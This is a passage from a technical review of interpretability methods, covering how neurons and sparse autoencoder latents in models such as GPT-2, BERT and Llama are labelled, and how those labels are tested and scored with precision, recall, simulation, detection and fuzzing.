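Each unstable latent has little effect. Unstable latents are active on 0.18% of tokens on average, against 0.44% for stable ones, and many respond to word fragments or punctuation. Removing them damaged the reconstruction and GPT-2's predictions much less than removing stable ones, even when the researchers removed four times as many. The share of unstable latents also depends on the SAE's design. An SAE with the standard loss had only 0.3% unstable latents, but it explained 83.3% of the variance in the activations, compared with 89.2% for the TopK design.

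The unstable latents from one seed lie mostly in a lower-dimensional subspace of the activation space, and those from other seeds lie in nearly the same subspace, so they are not simply noise. Gerasimov and colleagues reproduced this with 100 artificial features in 32 dimensions, 20 of which they confined to a single plane. SAEs from different seeds found the other 80 almost perfectly each time, but the latents for the 20 features in the plane reappeared only about a quarter of the time. Many different pairs of directions can describe every point in a plane, so the random start can influence which pair the SAE uses. The experiment shows that this mechanism can produce unstable latents, though it may not account for all of them in GPT-2.

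Two analysts comparing SAEs trained from different seeds would find different labels for the same region of activation space, and might blame a labeling mistake or ambiguity in the network. Within one SAE, the seed would not make a latent seem to change its meaning. Training a second SAE from a different seed is an easy way to check whether a latent depends on the seed. If the second SAE has no matching latent, the subspace is a better thing to label.

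### Features with more than one dimension

A single direction can't correctly represent some features, even with perfect training. *Not All Language Model Features Are One-Dimensionally Linear* (Engels et al., 2024) found that GPT-2 and Mistral 7B represent the days of the week and the months of the year in circles. It also showed that Mistral 7B and Llama 3 8B use such circles to count forward by a number of days or months, wrapping around at the end of the week or year.

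On an idealised circle, neighbouring days of the week are about 51 degrees apart. Projecting each day onto the Monday direction gives 1 for Monday, 0.62 for Sunday and Tuesday, −0.22 for Wednesday and Saturday, and −0.90 for Thursday and Friday. If this direction were labelled "Monday", it would look like an imprecise detector that also responds to the neighbouring days. Moving one day forward raises the projection when starting from Sunday and lowers it when starting from Monday, so "tomorrow" seems to have opposite effects in different contexts. In the plane, "tomorrow" is always the same 51-degree turn, and the apparent context dependence comes entirely from measuring one coordinate where the network uses two.

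The difficulty remains with an SAE, since each of its latents also has a single direction. Leask and colleagues mention a cluster of GPT-2 latents that together trace the cycle of the days of the week. A label for the whole cluster would capture more than separate labels for its members.

### When to use latents and when to use directions

If the analyst already knows which concept to look for, a direction from labelled examples seems the better choice. In Chanin and colleagues' test on first letters, none of the Gemma SAEs had latents that matched a probe. *Sparse Autoencoders for Mechanistic Interpretability in NLP* (Lamsiyah, Danilov and colleagues, 2026), a survey of 138 studies, includes a comparison of ways to make Llama 3.1 8B answer in a chosen language. On a combined measure of language and relevance, a difference of means scored 84.5 when computed on raw activations and 42.3 when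 computed on SAE latents. The two methods used different layers, so the SAE may not account for the whole gap.

Lamsiyah and colleagues also warn that an inactive latent does not prove the information is absent. This matters most when an analyst wants to rule something out, for example that a model represents a topic it should not use.

Latents are more useful than probes when nobody knows in advance what to look for, because training a probe requires labelled examples of a known concept. The two methods also work well in sequence. An analyst can use a latent to identify a candidate concept, collect examples of it, train a probe, and then examine the inputs on which the probe responds but the latent does not. If another latent is active on those inputs and its decoder column contains the probe's direction, the likely explanation is absorption rather than a change in the feature's meaning.

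## Writing a label from the inputs that activate a unit

Analysts usually label a neuron, direction or latent by collecting inputs that activate it and describing what those inputs have in common. All three give one number per input, so the same procedure works for each:

1. Run a large corpus through the network and record the activation on every token or sentence.
2. Pick out some of the inputs, usually the ones with the highest activations.
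3. Describe what these examples share. This description is the first label.
4. Find or write new inputs for which the label makes a prediction, and record the activations they produce.
5. Revise the label wherever a prediction fails, and test it again.

Many published labels come from the first three steps alone. Meng, Guo and colleagues (2026) object in *SAEVerbalizer* that such a label describes what the examples have in common, which may not be what the latent represents. For example, ten passages about coffee may also all be about breakfast or contain the word "cup".

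A label is too broad if it covers inputs that leave the unit inactive, and too narrow if it excludes inputs that activate the unit. Lormand used dried coffee to show that the label *cup with coffee* was too broad, and fake coffee to suggest that it was also too narrow. An analyst who tries only inputs that fit the label will never discover that it is too narrow.

### People, single prompts and agents

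People can carry out all five steps, but they disagree about what counts as a pattern. In *An Interpretability Illusion for BERT*, Bolukbasi, Pearce and colleagues (2021) had six annotators look for patterns in small sets of sentences. One annotator reported 23 patterns for 40 directions, and another reported 40 patterns for 25 directions.

People are also too slow to label the latents of sparse autoencoders (SAEs). The SAEs that Ronge and colleagues studied have 32,768 latents for each of the 32 layers of Llama 3.1 8B, or over a million in all. The language model o4-mini wrote their labels. Usually, the labelling model is given a latent's top examples once and produces one answer, which it cannot test. Neuronpedia, a website that hosts SAEs for many open models, publishes such labels. *Revising and Falsifying Sparse Autoencoder Feature Explanations* (Ma, Pfrommer and Sojoudi, 2025) reports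 that automatic labels tend to be too broad and to ignore polysemanticity.

Newer systems automate the testing as well. *SAGE* (Han, Xu and colleagues, 2025) describes an agent that starts from a latent's ten top examples and writes four rival labels. For each label, it writes a text that should activate the latent, runs the text through the network and measures the activation. Depending on the result, it accepts the label, rejects it, rewords it, or tries another text to find out why the prediction failed. If it accepts several labels that do not overlap, the final description includes them all.

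One latent in the language model Qwen3-4B had the one-pass label "English negative contractions using 'n't'". The agent tried "won't" and "don't", but neither activated the latent, so the agent narrowed the label to "can't". These two words tested the original label in the same way as Lormand's dried coffee, and showed that it was too broad.

Han and colleagues compared their agent with one-pass labelling on ten latents from each of four layers in three models, using GPT-5 to write the labels in both cases. In all twelve layers, texts written from the agent's labels activated the latents more reliably than texts written from the one-pass labels. The agent's labels also predicted activations on other text better, but by a smaller margin. The agent chooses its labels by whether texts written from them activate the latent, so its larger advantage on that measure is unsurprising.

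Tests of this kind are also better at catching labels that are too broad than labels that are too narrow. One InceptionV1 neuron responds to both dog noses and metal poles, but the label "dog noses" would pass every test that showed the neuron only dog noses. Starting from four rival labels helps only if the ten examples include both noses and poles.

Ma, Pfrommer and Sojoudi instead collect counterexamples, which are sentences that closely resemble the activating ones but do not activate the latent. If the label covers those sentences too, it is too broad. *Contrastive Semantic Projection* (2026) applies the same idea to vision models, using images that resemble a neuron's top images but activate it only weakly. Suppose a neuron responds to snow, and its top images all show dogs in snow. A labeller who saw only those might write "dog", but weak activation on pictures of dogs on grass would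 rule that out.

Agents for vision models appeared somewhat earlier. *LINE* (2026) lists MAIA (2024) and OpenMAIA (2025) as the first. The instructions for OpenMAIA, which *AnyBottle* (2026) reprints, require a final answer after 25 rounds of experiments, written as a list joined by "OR" if the neuron is selective for several concepts. Such a list allows for polysemanticity, but it can only contain concepts that the agent tested. LINE needs only a small language model and an image generator, and it keeps a record of every concept tested. The agent in *From Input to Output* (2026) chooses its own experiments and saves successful revisions as "skills" to use on later latents. It also labels what a latent does to the output, which requires a different kind of test.

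Meng and colleagues write labels without using examples. They add a latent's decoder direction to the activations of a Gemma 3 model whose later layers they have trained to describe such directions. With the largest model and the most training data, the description agreed with the Neuronpedia label for 52.3% of a standard sample of unseen latents. With the smallest model and a late layer, agreement was as low as 3.9%. The model learned from quality-filtered Neuronpedia labels, which were based on top examples, so it could easily reproduce mistakes in those labels. Meng and colleagues do not treat agreement as proof that a description is correct.

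### A narrow corpus

All of these labellers depend on which examples they see. Bolukbasi and colleagues showed in 2021 how badly a single corpus can mislead. They studied BERT, an early language model from Google, and ran 624,712 sentences from four collections through it:

- 164,246 questions from the website Quora;
- 58,645 sentences from a question-answering dataset based on Wikipedia;
- 203,736 sentences from Wikipedia at large;
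- 198,085 sentences from online novels.

For each sentence they recorded the 768 activations in BERT's final layer at a special token that stands for the whole sentence.

In the Quora data, the sentences that most activated neuron 221 were questions about the meaning of songs. In the question-answering data, the top sentences were about historical events and began with a date. In the top sentences from the novels, characters pulled a document out of a briefcase or a walkie-talkie out of a coat. Each set of sentences suggests a clear label, but the three labels are unrelated.

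To find out how common this was, the researchers picked 25 neurons and 33 random directions, and took the top ten sentences for each from one of the datasets. For comparison, they drew 29 sets of ten sentences at random. Two annotators judged each set. They knew which dataset the sentences came from, but not whether the sentences were top or random ones. Both annotators found a pattern for 80% of the neurons, 82% of the random directions and 14% of the random sets. Across the four datasets, a neuron showed 2.5 distinct patterns on average. If each neuron had stood for one concept visible in every dataset, the average would have been 1.

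Perhaps the most damaging result is that directions picked at random produced patterns as often as neurons did, even though there is no reason to think BERT uses random directions. A clear pattern among the top ten sentences is therefore very weak evidence that a direction encodes anything.

Bolukbasi and colleagues give three causes. First, the datasets occupy regions of BERT's activation space distinct enough that a linear classifier can tell with high accuracy which dataset a sentence came from. The sentences furthest along a given direction therefore come from a different region for each dataset. Second, BERT places similar sentences close together, so the ten sentences furthest along any direction are often neighbours and share a topic even if the direction is unrelated to it. Third, annotators readily see patterns.

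To test the explanation from neighbours, the researchers compared the similarities among the top sentences with the similarities between each top sentence and its nearest neighbours in the whole space. The two distributions overlapped more for directions with a pattern (overlap score 0.026) than for those without (0.010). The difference is statistically significant, but both scores are low on a scale that runs to 1. The result supports the explanation but doesn't show that it accounts for most of the patterns.

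BERT has some directions that mean the same thing across datasets. The researchers sorted sentences into five groups by a neuron's activation and checked whether the frequency of a given word rose or fell steadily from group to group. Within a single dataset, 23 to 30% of neuron-word pairs showed such a trend. Only 1.9% showed one in all four datasets, though this is still far more than chance would produce. Most of the regularities an analyst could find in one dataset would therefore not carry over to the others.

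Neuron 221 may have the same content in all three datasets despite its three labels. As with neuron 1 in the example of three features in a plane, each dataset may contain only part of what the neuron responds to. Bolukbasi and colleagues recommend repeating the procedure on several datasets. A label that holds only on Quora questions should include that restriction.

### Reading only the strongest activations

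A broad corpus does not help much if the labeller reads only the sentences that activate a unit most. In the Quora data, the 1% of sentences furthest from the others filled 48% of the places in the neurons' top-ten lists. Removing these outliers did not make the illusion go away, but their share of the lists shows that labellers typically read unusual sentences.

In 1995, István Berkeley and four colleagues published a method that uses a unit's whole range of activations. Berkeley's *What the #$*%! is a Subsymbol?* later applied the results to Smolensky's theory, since they give an idea of what single units stand for in a network that learned its own weights. The network judged simple logical arguments, such as "If A then B; A; therefore B". It had 14 input units, ten hidden units and three output units, which gave the argument's type and whether it was valid. The hidden units had a bell-shaped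 activation function, so each was most active when its total input was close to one particular value.

After training, the researchers ran all 576 arguments through the network again and plotted every activation of each hidden unit along a line. The points often fell into separate bands. For each band, they then looked for "definite features", which are input values shared by every argument in the band, or pairs of input values that are always equal or always opposite. Hidden unit 8 had three bands, and the connective in the first premise explained them completely:

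| Band | Arguments | Mean activation | Connective |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 192 | 0.03 | OR |
| B | 192 | 0.11 | IF...THEN |
| C | 192 | 0.82 | NOT BOTH...AND |

An analyst who read only the strongest activations would label this unit "NOT BOTH...AND". That label is right for band C, but it wrongly implies that the unit responds the same way to the other 384 arguments. The difference between 0.03 and 0.11 looks like noise around zero until the analyst sorts the arguments by connective. A single label, "which connective the first premise has", covers all three bands.

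Unit 3 is harder to label. Its top band, with a median activation of 0.99, contains 86 arguments in which the conclusion repeats the first letter of the first premise and the second premise repeats the other letter. "A or B; not B; therefore A" has this form. A band at 0.81 contains 12 arguments that share this repetition, the connective OR, and a particular arrangement of negations. Another 456 arguments lie near zero and share no definite feature. The researchers took bands like this one to contain inputs the unit is not sensitive to. The published counts leave out 22 of the 576 arguments. Berkeley says that unit 8 was not typical, and that finding one label for the whole unit was far less straightforward for many units.

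Combinations of bands were also informative. Every valid argument of the form "If A then B; A; therefore B" put the ten hidden units into the same ten bands. The definite features of those bands nearly matched the textbook rule for such arguments.

This was an unusually easy case. The researchers could check every argument the network had learned, so they had no sampling problem, and they designed the method for units with bell-shaped activation functions. Activations in language models rarely separate so cleanly.

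Haider, Rizwan and colleagues (2025), in *Neurons Speak in Ranges*, look for something similar in BERT, GPT-2 and Llama-3.2-3B. They take texts that already have a category, such as sports or business news, and record a neuron's activation on all the texts in each category. For a given neuron and category, the activations roughly follow a normal distribution. They then assign the category *c* a range of the neuron's activations instead of the whole neuron:

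$$\text{range}(c) = [\mu_c - \tau\sigma_c,\ \mu_c + \tau\sigma_c]$$

Here $\mu_c$ and $\sigma_c$ are the mean and standard deviation of the activations for the category, and $\tau$ is 2.5, which covers almost 99% of a normal distribution.

They also read texts from different parts of the range. Neuron 1525 in Llama is mainly associated with science and technology news. Texts near the middle of its distribution were about microprocessors. Those near the upper end mixed technology with business, such as subscription plans for Wi-Fi, and those near the lower end included mentions of marathons and soldiers. Someone who read only the upper end might well label the neuron "technology companies".

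As a causal check, Haider and colleagues set activations to zero in the second-to-last layer while the model sorted texts into 14 topics. In GPT-2, zeroing half of the neurons regardless of their activation lowered accuracy by 81 percentage points on the target topic and 15 on the other topics. Zeroing the same neurons only when their activations fell within the target topic's range lowered accuracy by 78 and 1.5 points, respectively. Zeroing by range was much less selective in Llama. With 30% of its neurons zeroed, accuracy on the other topics fell by 66 points when zeroing was limited to the range and by 91 when it was not.

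Overlap between ranges is probably part of the reason. With $\tau$ at 2.5, each range is five standard deviations wide, so two equally spread categories have separate ranges only if their means are at least five standard deviations apart. If the means are two standard deviations apart, about 69% of one category's activations fall inside the other's range. Haider and colleagues report substantial overlap in early layers and clearer separation starting around layers 5 and 6 of GPT-2.

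Even well-separated ranges would not show that a neuron has several contents. A neuron that tracked one graded property, such as how commercial a text is, would also have different average activations for sports, technology and business. Unit 8 in the logic network has three bands, but one label covers them all. Before settling on several labels, analysts should read examples from every part of a unit's range, including some near zero, and try to find one label that explains their order.

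### Coffee latents in Llama 3.1

SAE latents are zero on most tokens, which should make them easier to label than neurons. Ronge and colleagues checked labels for Llama 3.1 latents against new text. Several of the labels were good, including one for regret and mourning and one for lists. They picked their cases by hand, so their findings show what can go wrong but not how often it does.

Some of the bad labels seem to come from the sampling errors described above. One latent in layer 15 has a label about climate change but is active on more than 96% of tokens. A labeller who saw only its strongest activations could not have noticed this. A latent in layer 18 has the label "references to exposure to hazards or influential experiences", but it also activates on a photographer's exposure settings.

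In the coffin case, latent 30028 in layer 29 is labelled "references to coffee". It activates on the token "coff", which occurs in both "coffins" and "coffeeshop". The whole word "coffee" has its own token in the model's vocabulary, and the latent did not respond to the many coffee terms in a passage about a café. Its content seems to be the letters "coff". The examples used to write the label probably mentioned coffee more often than coffins. A latent in layer 1 is labelled "words and phrases related to coffee and coffins", so automatic labelling can pick up on the string when the examples include both words.

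Steering gave conflicting evidence about this latent. Ronge and colleagues gave the model an unfinished sentence about five people at a funeral who "lowered the", which it normally completed with "coffin". With strong steering against the latent, it wrote "casket" instead, which fits the string reading. But steering towards the latent after "My favorite drink is" changed the answer from a margarita to coffee. Someone who tried only that prompt would have thought the label was right.

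If a latent that responds to a string of letters is labelled as a concept, the fault is in the label, not the latent. Wang, Yang and colleagues (2026) suggest in *Beyond Token Scale* that latents of this general sort are common. They sampled 1,000 latents at random from an SAE for Qwen3.5-9B and examined ten passages that strongly activated each one. A latent passed if at least six of its passages shared a stable meaning that no surface rule, such as a fixed phrase, could account for. 17.2% passed, compared with 34.8% for an SAE trained on averages over longer stretches of text.

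The same confusion affects latents that seem to stand for reasoning. *Falsifying Sparse Autoencoder Reasoning Features in Language Models* (Ma, Liang and colleagues, 2026) tests these latents by inserting tokens into other text and by using a language model to find counterexamples. To show what to look for, Wang and colleagues give the examples "Please wait by the entrance", which contains a typical cue for a change of plan but no change of plan, and "The route is blocked; let's return and try another", which has the change without the cue.

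In Ronge and colleagues' tests, similar labels were also a poor guide to how latents differ. Five latents in layer 18 have labels about coffee. For each label, the researchers chose ten terms that should suit it best, such as "Latte art" for the one on café culture. The latent with the matching label was the most active for only two of the five groups of terms.

They then tried three coffee latents on single words and short phrases, to see how much the surrounding words mattered:

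| Latent | Label | Activation |
|---|---|---|
| 7546, layer 18 | "references to drinks, particularly wine and coffee" | Mainly after "cup of" or "drank", even if the next word is "poison"; none on "coffee" alone |
| 17320, layer 17 | "topics related to coffee, including its origins, effects, and cultural significance" | Weak on "coffee" alone; also on "Africa" in "coffee from Africa", but not in "zebras from Africa" |
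| 9463, layer 18 | "mentions of coffee and related terms" | On "coffee" and related words, even after a string of nonsense |

The labels don't show that latent 7546 depends heavily on the preceding words while latent 9463 hardly does. A reader of the labels would expect both to respond to the word "coffee".

Steering also distinguished these two latents. At a coefficient of 2, latent 9463 changed the model's stated favourite drink to coffee. Latent 7546 made it a glass of cold water at a coefficient of 5 and a glass of wine at 10. A latent for tennis had a less orderly effect, changing the model's stated favourite sport from baseball to soccer at a coefficient of 1 and to tennis only at 2.

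Latent 7546 may have the wrong label. "Something that a person is drinking" would explain why it responds to a cup of poison but not to "coffee" alone, and why steering leads to water and wine. If that label is right, the latent's content is the same in every phrase Ronge and colleagues tried. "Whatever follows 'cup of' or 'drank'" explains the activations equally well, but not the steering. The phrase "a cup of flour" would help decide between the two labels, because it should activate the latent only if the second is right.

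## Scoring a label on text the labeller has not seen

A test phrase such as "a cup of flour" can show which of two labels is better, but not how good that label is. To measure that, a tester gives a judge the label and some text that the labeller never saw, without the activations. The judge, usually a language model, predicts where in the text the latent is active, and the score measures how well the predictions match the real activations. The text has to be new because a labeller can nearly always find a description that fits the examples it started from.

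### Precision, recall and the scores in use

The simplest scores treat a label as a yes-or-no test. If *A* is the set of tokens on which a latent is active and *L* is the set that its label covers, then

$$\text{precision} = \frac{|A \cap L|}{|L|}, \qquad \text{recall} = \frac{|A \cap L|}{|A|}$$

A label that is too broad has low precision, and one that is too narrow has low recall. For the label *cup with coffee*, Lormand's dried coffee lowers precision and his fake coffee lowers recall. The F1 score is 2 × precision × recall / (precision + recall), which is high only when both are high.

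*Evaluating Neuron Explanations* (Oikarinen, Yan and Weng, 2025) gives the example of a neuron that responds to pets. The test pictures show two dogs, a cat, a bear, a monkey and a flamingo.

| Label | Recall | Precision | F1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| dog | 0.67 | 1 | 0.80 |
| cat | 0.33 | 1 | 0.50 |
| pet | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| animal | 1 | 0.5 | 0.67 |

Perhaps the most common check is to show people the inputs that most activate a neuron and ask whether the label fits them. Oikarinen and colleagues point out that this measures only recall, so "animal" would score as well as "pet" for a neuron that responds only to pets.

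If a neuron responds only to flying birds but has the label "bird", its response to birds will seem to depend on context, and a score that ignores precision will not reveal the mistake.

Simulation scoring asks for more than a yes or no. The judge guesses how active the latent is on every token, and the score is the Pearson correlation between the guesses $\hat{a}_t$ and the real activations $a_t$:

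$$r = \frac{\sum_t (a_t - \bar{a})(\hat{a}_t - \bar{\hat{a}})}{\sqrt{\sum_t (a_t - \bar{a})^2}\,\sqrt{\sum_t (\hat{a}_t - \bar{\hat{a}})^2}}$$

The bars denote averages over all test tokens. A score of 1 means the guesses rise and fall exactly in line with the activations, whatever scale the judge uses, and 0 means no linear relation.

In *Automatically Interpreting Millions of Features in Large Language Models* (2025), Paulo, Mallen and colleagues introduced two tests that take less compute. In detection, the judge reads the label and several short passages, and decides whether the latent is active anywhere in each passage. In fuzzing, the tester marks some tokens in each passage, and the judge decides whether the marked tokens fit the label. For example, if the label is about positions in American football, the judge should answer yes when "tight end" is marked, and no when "about" and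 "men" are marked in a passage about offensive line coaches.

Testers often report detection and fuzzing as balanced accuracy:

$$\text{balanced accuracy} = \tfrac{1}{2}\left(\text{share of active examples accepted} + \text{share of inactive examples rejected}\right)$$

A judge that guesses at random scores 0.5.

### Why rare latents get flattering scores

Suppose a latent is active on 1 token in 1,000. A judge using its label catches 90% of the active tokens and wrongly flags 1% of the rest. Both columns below use these rates, but the second test has equal numbers of active and inactive tokens.

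| | 100,000 tokens of ordinary text | 100 active and 100 inactive tokens |
|---|---|---|
| Active tokens flagged | 90 of 100 | 90 of 100 |
| Inactive tokens flagged | 999 of 99,900 | 1 of 100 |
| Balanced accuracy | 94.5% | 94.5% |
| Precision | 8% | 99% |
| F1 | 0.15 | 0.94 |
| Correlation | 0.27 | 0.89 |

In ordinary text, only about 8% of the tokens the judge flags are ones on which the latent is active. In general, if the latent is active on a share *p* of tokens, and the judge flags a share *h* of the active ones and a share *f* of the others, then

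$$\text{precision} = \frac{hp}{hp + f(1-p)}$$

Cutting the false alarm rate from 1% to 0.09% would raise precision from 8% to 50%, but balanced accuracy only from 94.5% to 95.0%. A false alarm doesn't always mean the label is wrong, because a careless judge can misapply a good label.

Oikarinen and colleagues checked 18 measures for this weakness. They took units from vision and language models, each with its best concept, and doubled the number of inputs counted as examples of the concept by adding random ones. The score should then fall, because the label has become too broad. Recall never fell. Balanced accuracy fell noticeably for only 54% of units, while correlation on a uniform sample fell for more than 99%. When half the sample consisted of top-activating inputs, correlation fell for only 60%. In a second test, they removed half of the examples, which makes the label too narrow. Five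 measures passed both tests, including F1 and correlation on a uniform sample. Units that are rarely active caused most of the failures. In simulations with units active on more than 10% of inputs, every measure except recall detected the doubling.

However, a uniform sample often contains no active tokens when a latent is rare. *Rethinking SAE Evaluation* (Zhang and Wang, 2026) describes a latent that responds to mentions of Socrates and of Los Angeles, and is active on about 0.01% of tokens. A random sample of 1,000 tokens would have about a 90% chance of containing no active token, and such a sample could not test the label. Testers therefore add extra active examples. They can still estimate precision in ordinary text by putting the latent's true frequency into the formula above, but measuring a very low false-alarm rate takes many inactive examples.

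### GPT-2's neurons and their best labels

Bills, Cammarata and colleagues (2023) at OpenAI introduced simulation scoring in *Language models can explain neurons in language models*. GPT-4 wrote a label for each of the 307,200 neurons in GPT-2 XL, then simulated the neuron's activations from the label. According to Atkinson and Feucht (2024), in *Automated Interpretability*, the labels came from the 20 most activating of 50,000 texts. OpenAI thought the ideal way to score a label was to put the simulated activations into GPT-2 and measure how much its output changed. This took a lot of compute, so the researchers mostly used the correlation between simulated and real activations, which they found to be a reasonable substitute.

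When it announced the work, OpenAI said that the vast majority of the labels scored poorly and that GPT-4 wrote worse labels than people did. Over 1,000 neurons had labels that scored at least 0.8, but most of these neurons were "not very interesting". Atkinson and Feucht report that scores for neurons in layer 10 averaged 0.147 even when the sample included top-activating passages. The OpenAI team also searched for directions easier to label by repeatedly writing a label and adjusting the direction to match the activations simulated from that label. Scores for these directions averaged 0.718, but the procedure selects directions for their scores, so this does not show that GPT-2 uses them.

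Huang, Geiger and colleagues (2023), in *Rigorously Assessing Natural Language Explanations of Neurons*, tested 300 labels drawn at random from the highest-scoring ones, about 1,700 with scores of at least 0.8. For each label, GPT-3.5 listed 20 words or phrases that fit it, and the researchers placed these in sentences to see whether the neuron was active. They also searched a large corpus for text that activated the neuron and asked GPT-3.5 whether the text fit the label.

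Average precision was 0.64 and recall was 0.50, with a mean F1 of 0.56. Randomly chosen neurons scored zero. One neuron labelled "days of the week" was active on "Wednesday" but not on "Thursday", and also responded to a sentence about Philadelphia. A score of 0.8 from GPT-4 does not guarantee a good label. Among these 300 labels, F1 had a correlation of −0.1 with GPT-4's score. This does not show that simulation scores are useless for telling good labels from bad ones, because the scores were all above 0.8, and such a narrow range would weaken any correlation.

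OpenAI's sampling method explains how a bad label could score so well. Huang and colleagues imagine a neuron that is active only on "2000" but has the label "year 2000 and 2001". The test used five passages with top activations and five random passages, and only the random ones could contain "2001" without "2000". If 0.1% of passages mention 2001, the chance that at least one of the five random passages does is about 0.5%, so the label would get a perfect score in almost every test even though half of what it covers is wrong. Sampling passages that contain the words the label covers exposes the error.

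Huang and colleagues also tested whether GPT-2 XL used the neurons as the labels suggested. In their example, the model reads "The year after 2023 is", but some neurons are set to the activations they would have if the prompt mentioned 2000 instead. If those neurons carry the year, the answer should change to 2001. The actual tasks involved numbers, verb tenses and capital cities. The researchers replaced the activations of groups of neurons, starting with those whose labels scored highest.

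On most tasks, replacing neurons chosen by their labels changed the answer about as often as replacing neurons chosen at random. Labels about numbers did better, but still much worse than a method that picked neurons whose activations tracked the relevant words. The labels therefore missed more influential neurons in each layer. The experiments also cast doubt on whether neurons are the right units to label, because Huang and colleagues found no task in which replacing a single neuron had the predicted effect.

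Some of the labels were too vague to test properly. More than 30% of those in OpenAI's dataset contain the phrase "related to". Huang and colleagues ask whether "mentions of pizza and related food items" covers all Italian food, the ingredients of pizza, or both. The score depends on which reading the judge chooses.

### Labels for SAE latents

Paulo and colleagues applied the newer scores to SAE latents. Cost was one reason to replace simulation. They estimate that scoring 100,000 latents with Llama 3.1 70B as the judge costs about $680 with fuzzing and about $590 with detection, compared with $3,600 for the cheaper form of simulation.

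In their main tests, the same Llama model wrote labels for more than 500 latents from an SAE for Gemma 2 9B. They scored each label on 100 active and 100 inactive passages, taking ten active passages from each tenth of the latent's activation range. The median score was 0.76 for fuzzing and 0.74 for detection, against 0.51 for random labels. A quarter of the labels scored below 0.67 on fuzzing, and a quarter scored below 0.63 on detection. Labels from Claude 3.5 Sonnet did not score much higher than Llama's, and both scored about the same as labels written by a human.

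The labels scored better on average when the labeller saw examples from the whole activation range rather than only the top examples. For one latent, the label written from the top examples described buffers as things that separate or protect, and it scored 0.80 on fuzzing. The label written from the wider sample also covered "buff" and "Buffy", and it scored 0.95. But for another latent, the top examples were clearly about food and leftovers and the resulting label scored 0.89, while the wider sample produced a vague label about prepositions and articles that scored 0.57.

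A label can score high on one method and low on another, because the methods give the judge different tasks. The label "URLs or hyperlinks containing query parameters" scored 0.97 on fuzzing but only 0.19 on simulation. The judge could easily tell marked links from other marked text, but could not tell which part of a link would activate the latent. "Verbs that link a subject to additional information" scored 0.90 on fuzzing but 0.43 on detection. It describes the right kind of word but gives little indication of which sentences activate the latent. Across 800 labels, fuzzing scores had a rank correlation of 0.75 with simulation scores, compared with 0.44 for detection scores.

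People's ratings provide a partial check on the scores. In the study by Paulo and colleagues, human raters judged 81 labels against a total of 700 passages, on a scale from 1 (unrelated) to 4 (describes the activations). Their ratings had a rank correlation of 0.69 with fuzzing, 0.60 with simulation and 0.59 with detection. These figures don't measure how closely the raters agreed with one another. People may not agree closely, since Bolukbasi and colleagues' annotators counted very different numbers of patterns. Oikarinen, Yan and colleagues (2025) also warn in *Beyond Top Activations* that crowdsourced ratings of labels are often noisy and expensive.

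Agreement among automatic labellers is easier to collect. *DECODE* (2026) compares three labels for each of 16,384 latents by splitting the labels into phrases and grouping matching phrases. But labellers given the same unrepresentative examples may well agree on a wrong label.

Some recent scores are higher than those Paulo and colleagues reported. *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders* (2026) reports 0.90 for trained SAEs, but SAEs with randomised parts reached 0.87. It is hard to tell how much of the rise reflects better labels. Chen (2026) reports in *Scoring Explanations Without Reading Them* that van der Ben and others found that the scoring software's settings affect scores more than the SAE's design does.

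Averaging scores over latents may also hide the errors that matter most, because a mean gives every latent the same weight, however much activation it contributes. Zhang and Wang measured each latent's share of the total activation. In the typical SAE they studied, the ten most frequently active latents, out of thousands, contributed 7.8% of the activation on each input. The latents with the largest shares were systematically harder to interpret.

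### Recall bias and easy negatives

Bills and colleagues noticed in 2023 that labels were often too broad. Detection and fuzzing include examples where the unit is inactive, which should penalise such labels, but randomly chosen inactive examples are usually too easy to reject, even with a broad label.

A label's detection score depends heavily on which inactive examples the tester picks. *Building Auditable AI Text Detectors with Sparse Autoencoders* (2026) gives the example of a latent that is active on "Tom" only after "Hello". The label "the name Tom" covers every active token, so the label has perfect recall, but if 1 "Tom" in 50 follows "Hello", its precision is 2%. Random inactive passages hardly ever contain "Tom", so a careful judge using this label would still score close to 1 on detection. If half of the inactive passages contained "Tom" without "Hello", the judge would wrongly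 accept them and its balanced accuracy would drop to 0.75. If all of them did, it would drop to 0.5.

This tendency to reward labels that cover too much is called recall bias. To counter it, Ma and colleagues use their close counterexamples to score labels as well as to revise them. They report that these harder tests expose biases in existing labelling methods.

*Building Auditable AI Text Detectors with Sparse Autoencoders* also describes an informal attempt to measure how common the problem is. Language models turned some of the labels into regular expressions (exact search patterns for text), so the researchers could compute precision and recall without a judge. F1 was at least 99.5% for roughly half the latents, and the other half showed recall bias to varying degrees. These results may give too favourable an impression, because the method works better for latents that respond to particular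 words than for latents that represent broader ideas, which a search pattern can hardly capture.

Text written from a label, as in Han and colleagues' tests, can also expose low precision. In *SAEExplainer* (2026), a latent with a Neuronpedia label about web development instructions stayed inactive on text written to fit that label, but activated strongly on text about the Dart programming language. Another latent was labelled "third-person singular verbs" but actually responded to the word "Hates" in film titles. Oikarinen and colleagues point out that scores based on text written from a label have the opposite bias and favour labels that are too narrow.

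### High scores without reading the label

The way a tester builds the examples can also reveal the answers. Chen examined stored fuzzing runs on Neuronpedia for 500 randomly chosen latents of GPT-2 Small. Inactive passages had 3.6 marked tokens on average and active ones had 1.9, because the software uses different rules to mark them. Within a run, every inactive passage gets the same number of marks. Given this number, a rule that classifies a passage as active whenever its count differs had a balanced accuracy of 0.969 without using the label or the text. The language models, which used both, scored 0.838.

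Knowing the number in advance is a large advantage. But a version of the rule that uses only the marks in each run still scored 0.902 on another 500 latents, compared with 0.844 for the language models.

Simulation tests have similar flaws. In 91.3% of the active examples stored by Neuronpedia, the strongest activation is in the middle of the passage. Predicting 1 for the middle token and 0 for every other token, without using the label, gave an average correlation of 0.732. In OpenAI's files for GPT-2 XL, the five top-activating passages come first. Chen found that a rule based only on the order of passages scored 0.227 on a sample of 400 neurons, while GPT-4's simulations, which used the labels, scored 0.160.

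These results do not show that the language models used the cues. In the stored fuzzing runs, neither judge's answers tracked the number of marks, and giving active and inactive passages matching marks did not change one judge's typical score. Chen therefore does not claim that published rankings of labels are wrong, only that a score such as 0.84 means little on its own when a rule that ignores the label can score higher.

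Chen also cut passages at random points, which removes the cue from position. On 49 latents, a commercial model called Jev achieved an average correlation of 0.331 with the right labels and 0.013 with shuffled ones. The labels therefore carry information about the activations, though 0.331 is far from accurate prediction. Chen recommends reporting each score next to that of the best rule that ignores the label.

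### One label for many latents

Even an accurate label may fail to identify a latent, because it can be equally true of others. McCann (2026), in *Descriptive Collision in Sparse Autoencoder Auto-Interpretability*, calls this descriptive collision and looks for it in labels that experts wrote for the Sparse Feature Circuits project. The labels cover 722 latents from the language models Gemma 2 2B and Pythia 70M, but only 235 of them are distinct. 82.1% of the latents share a label with at least one other, and 101 are labelled "plural nouns".

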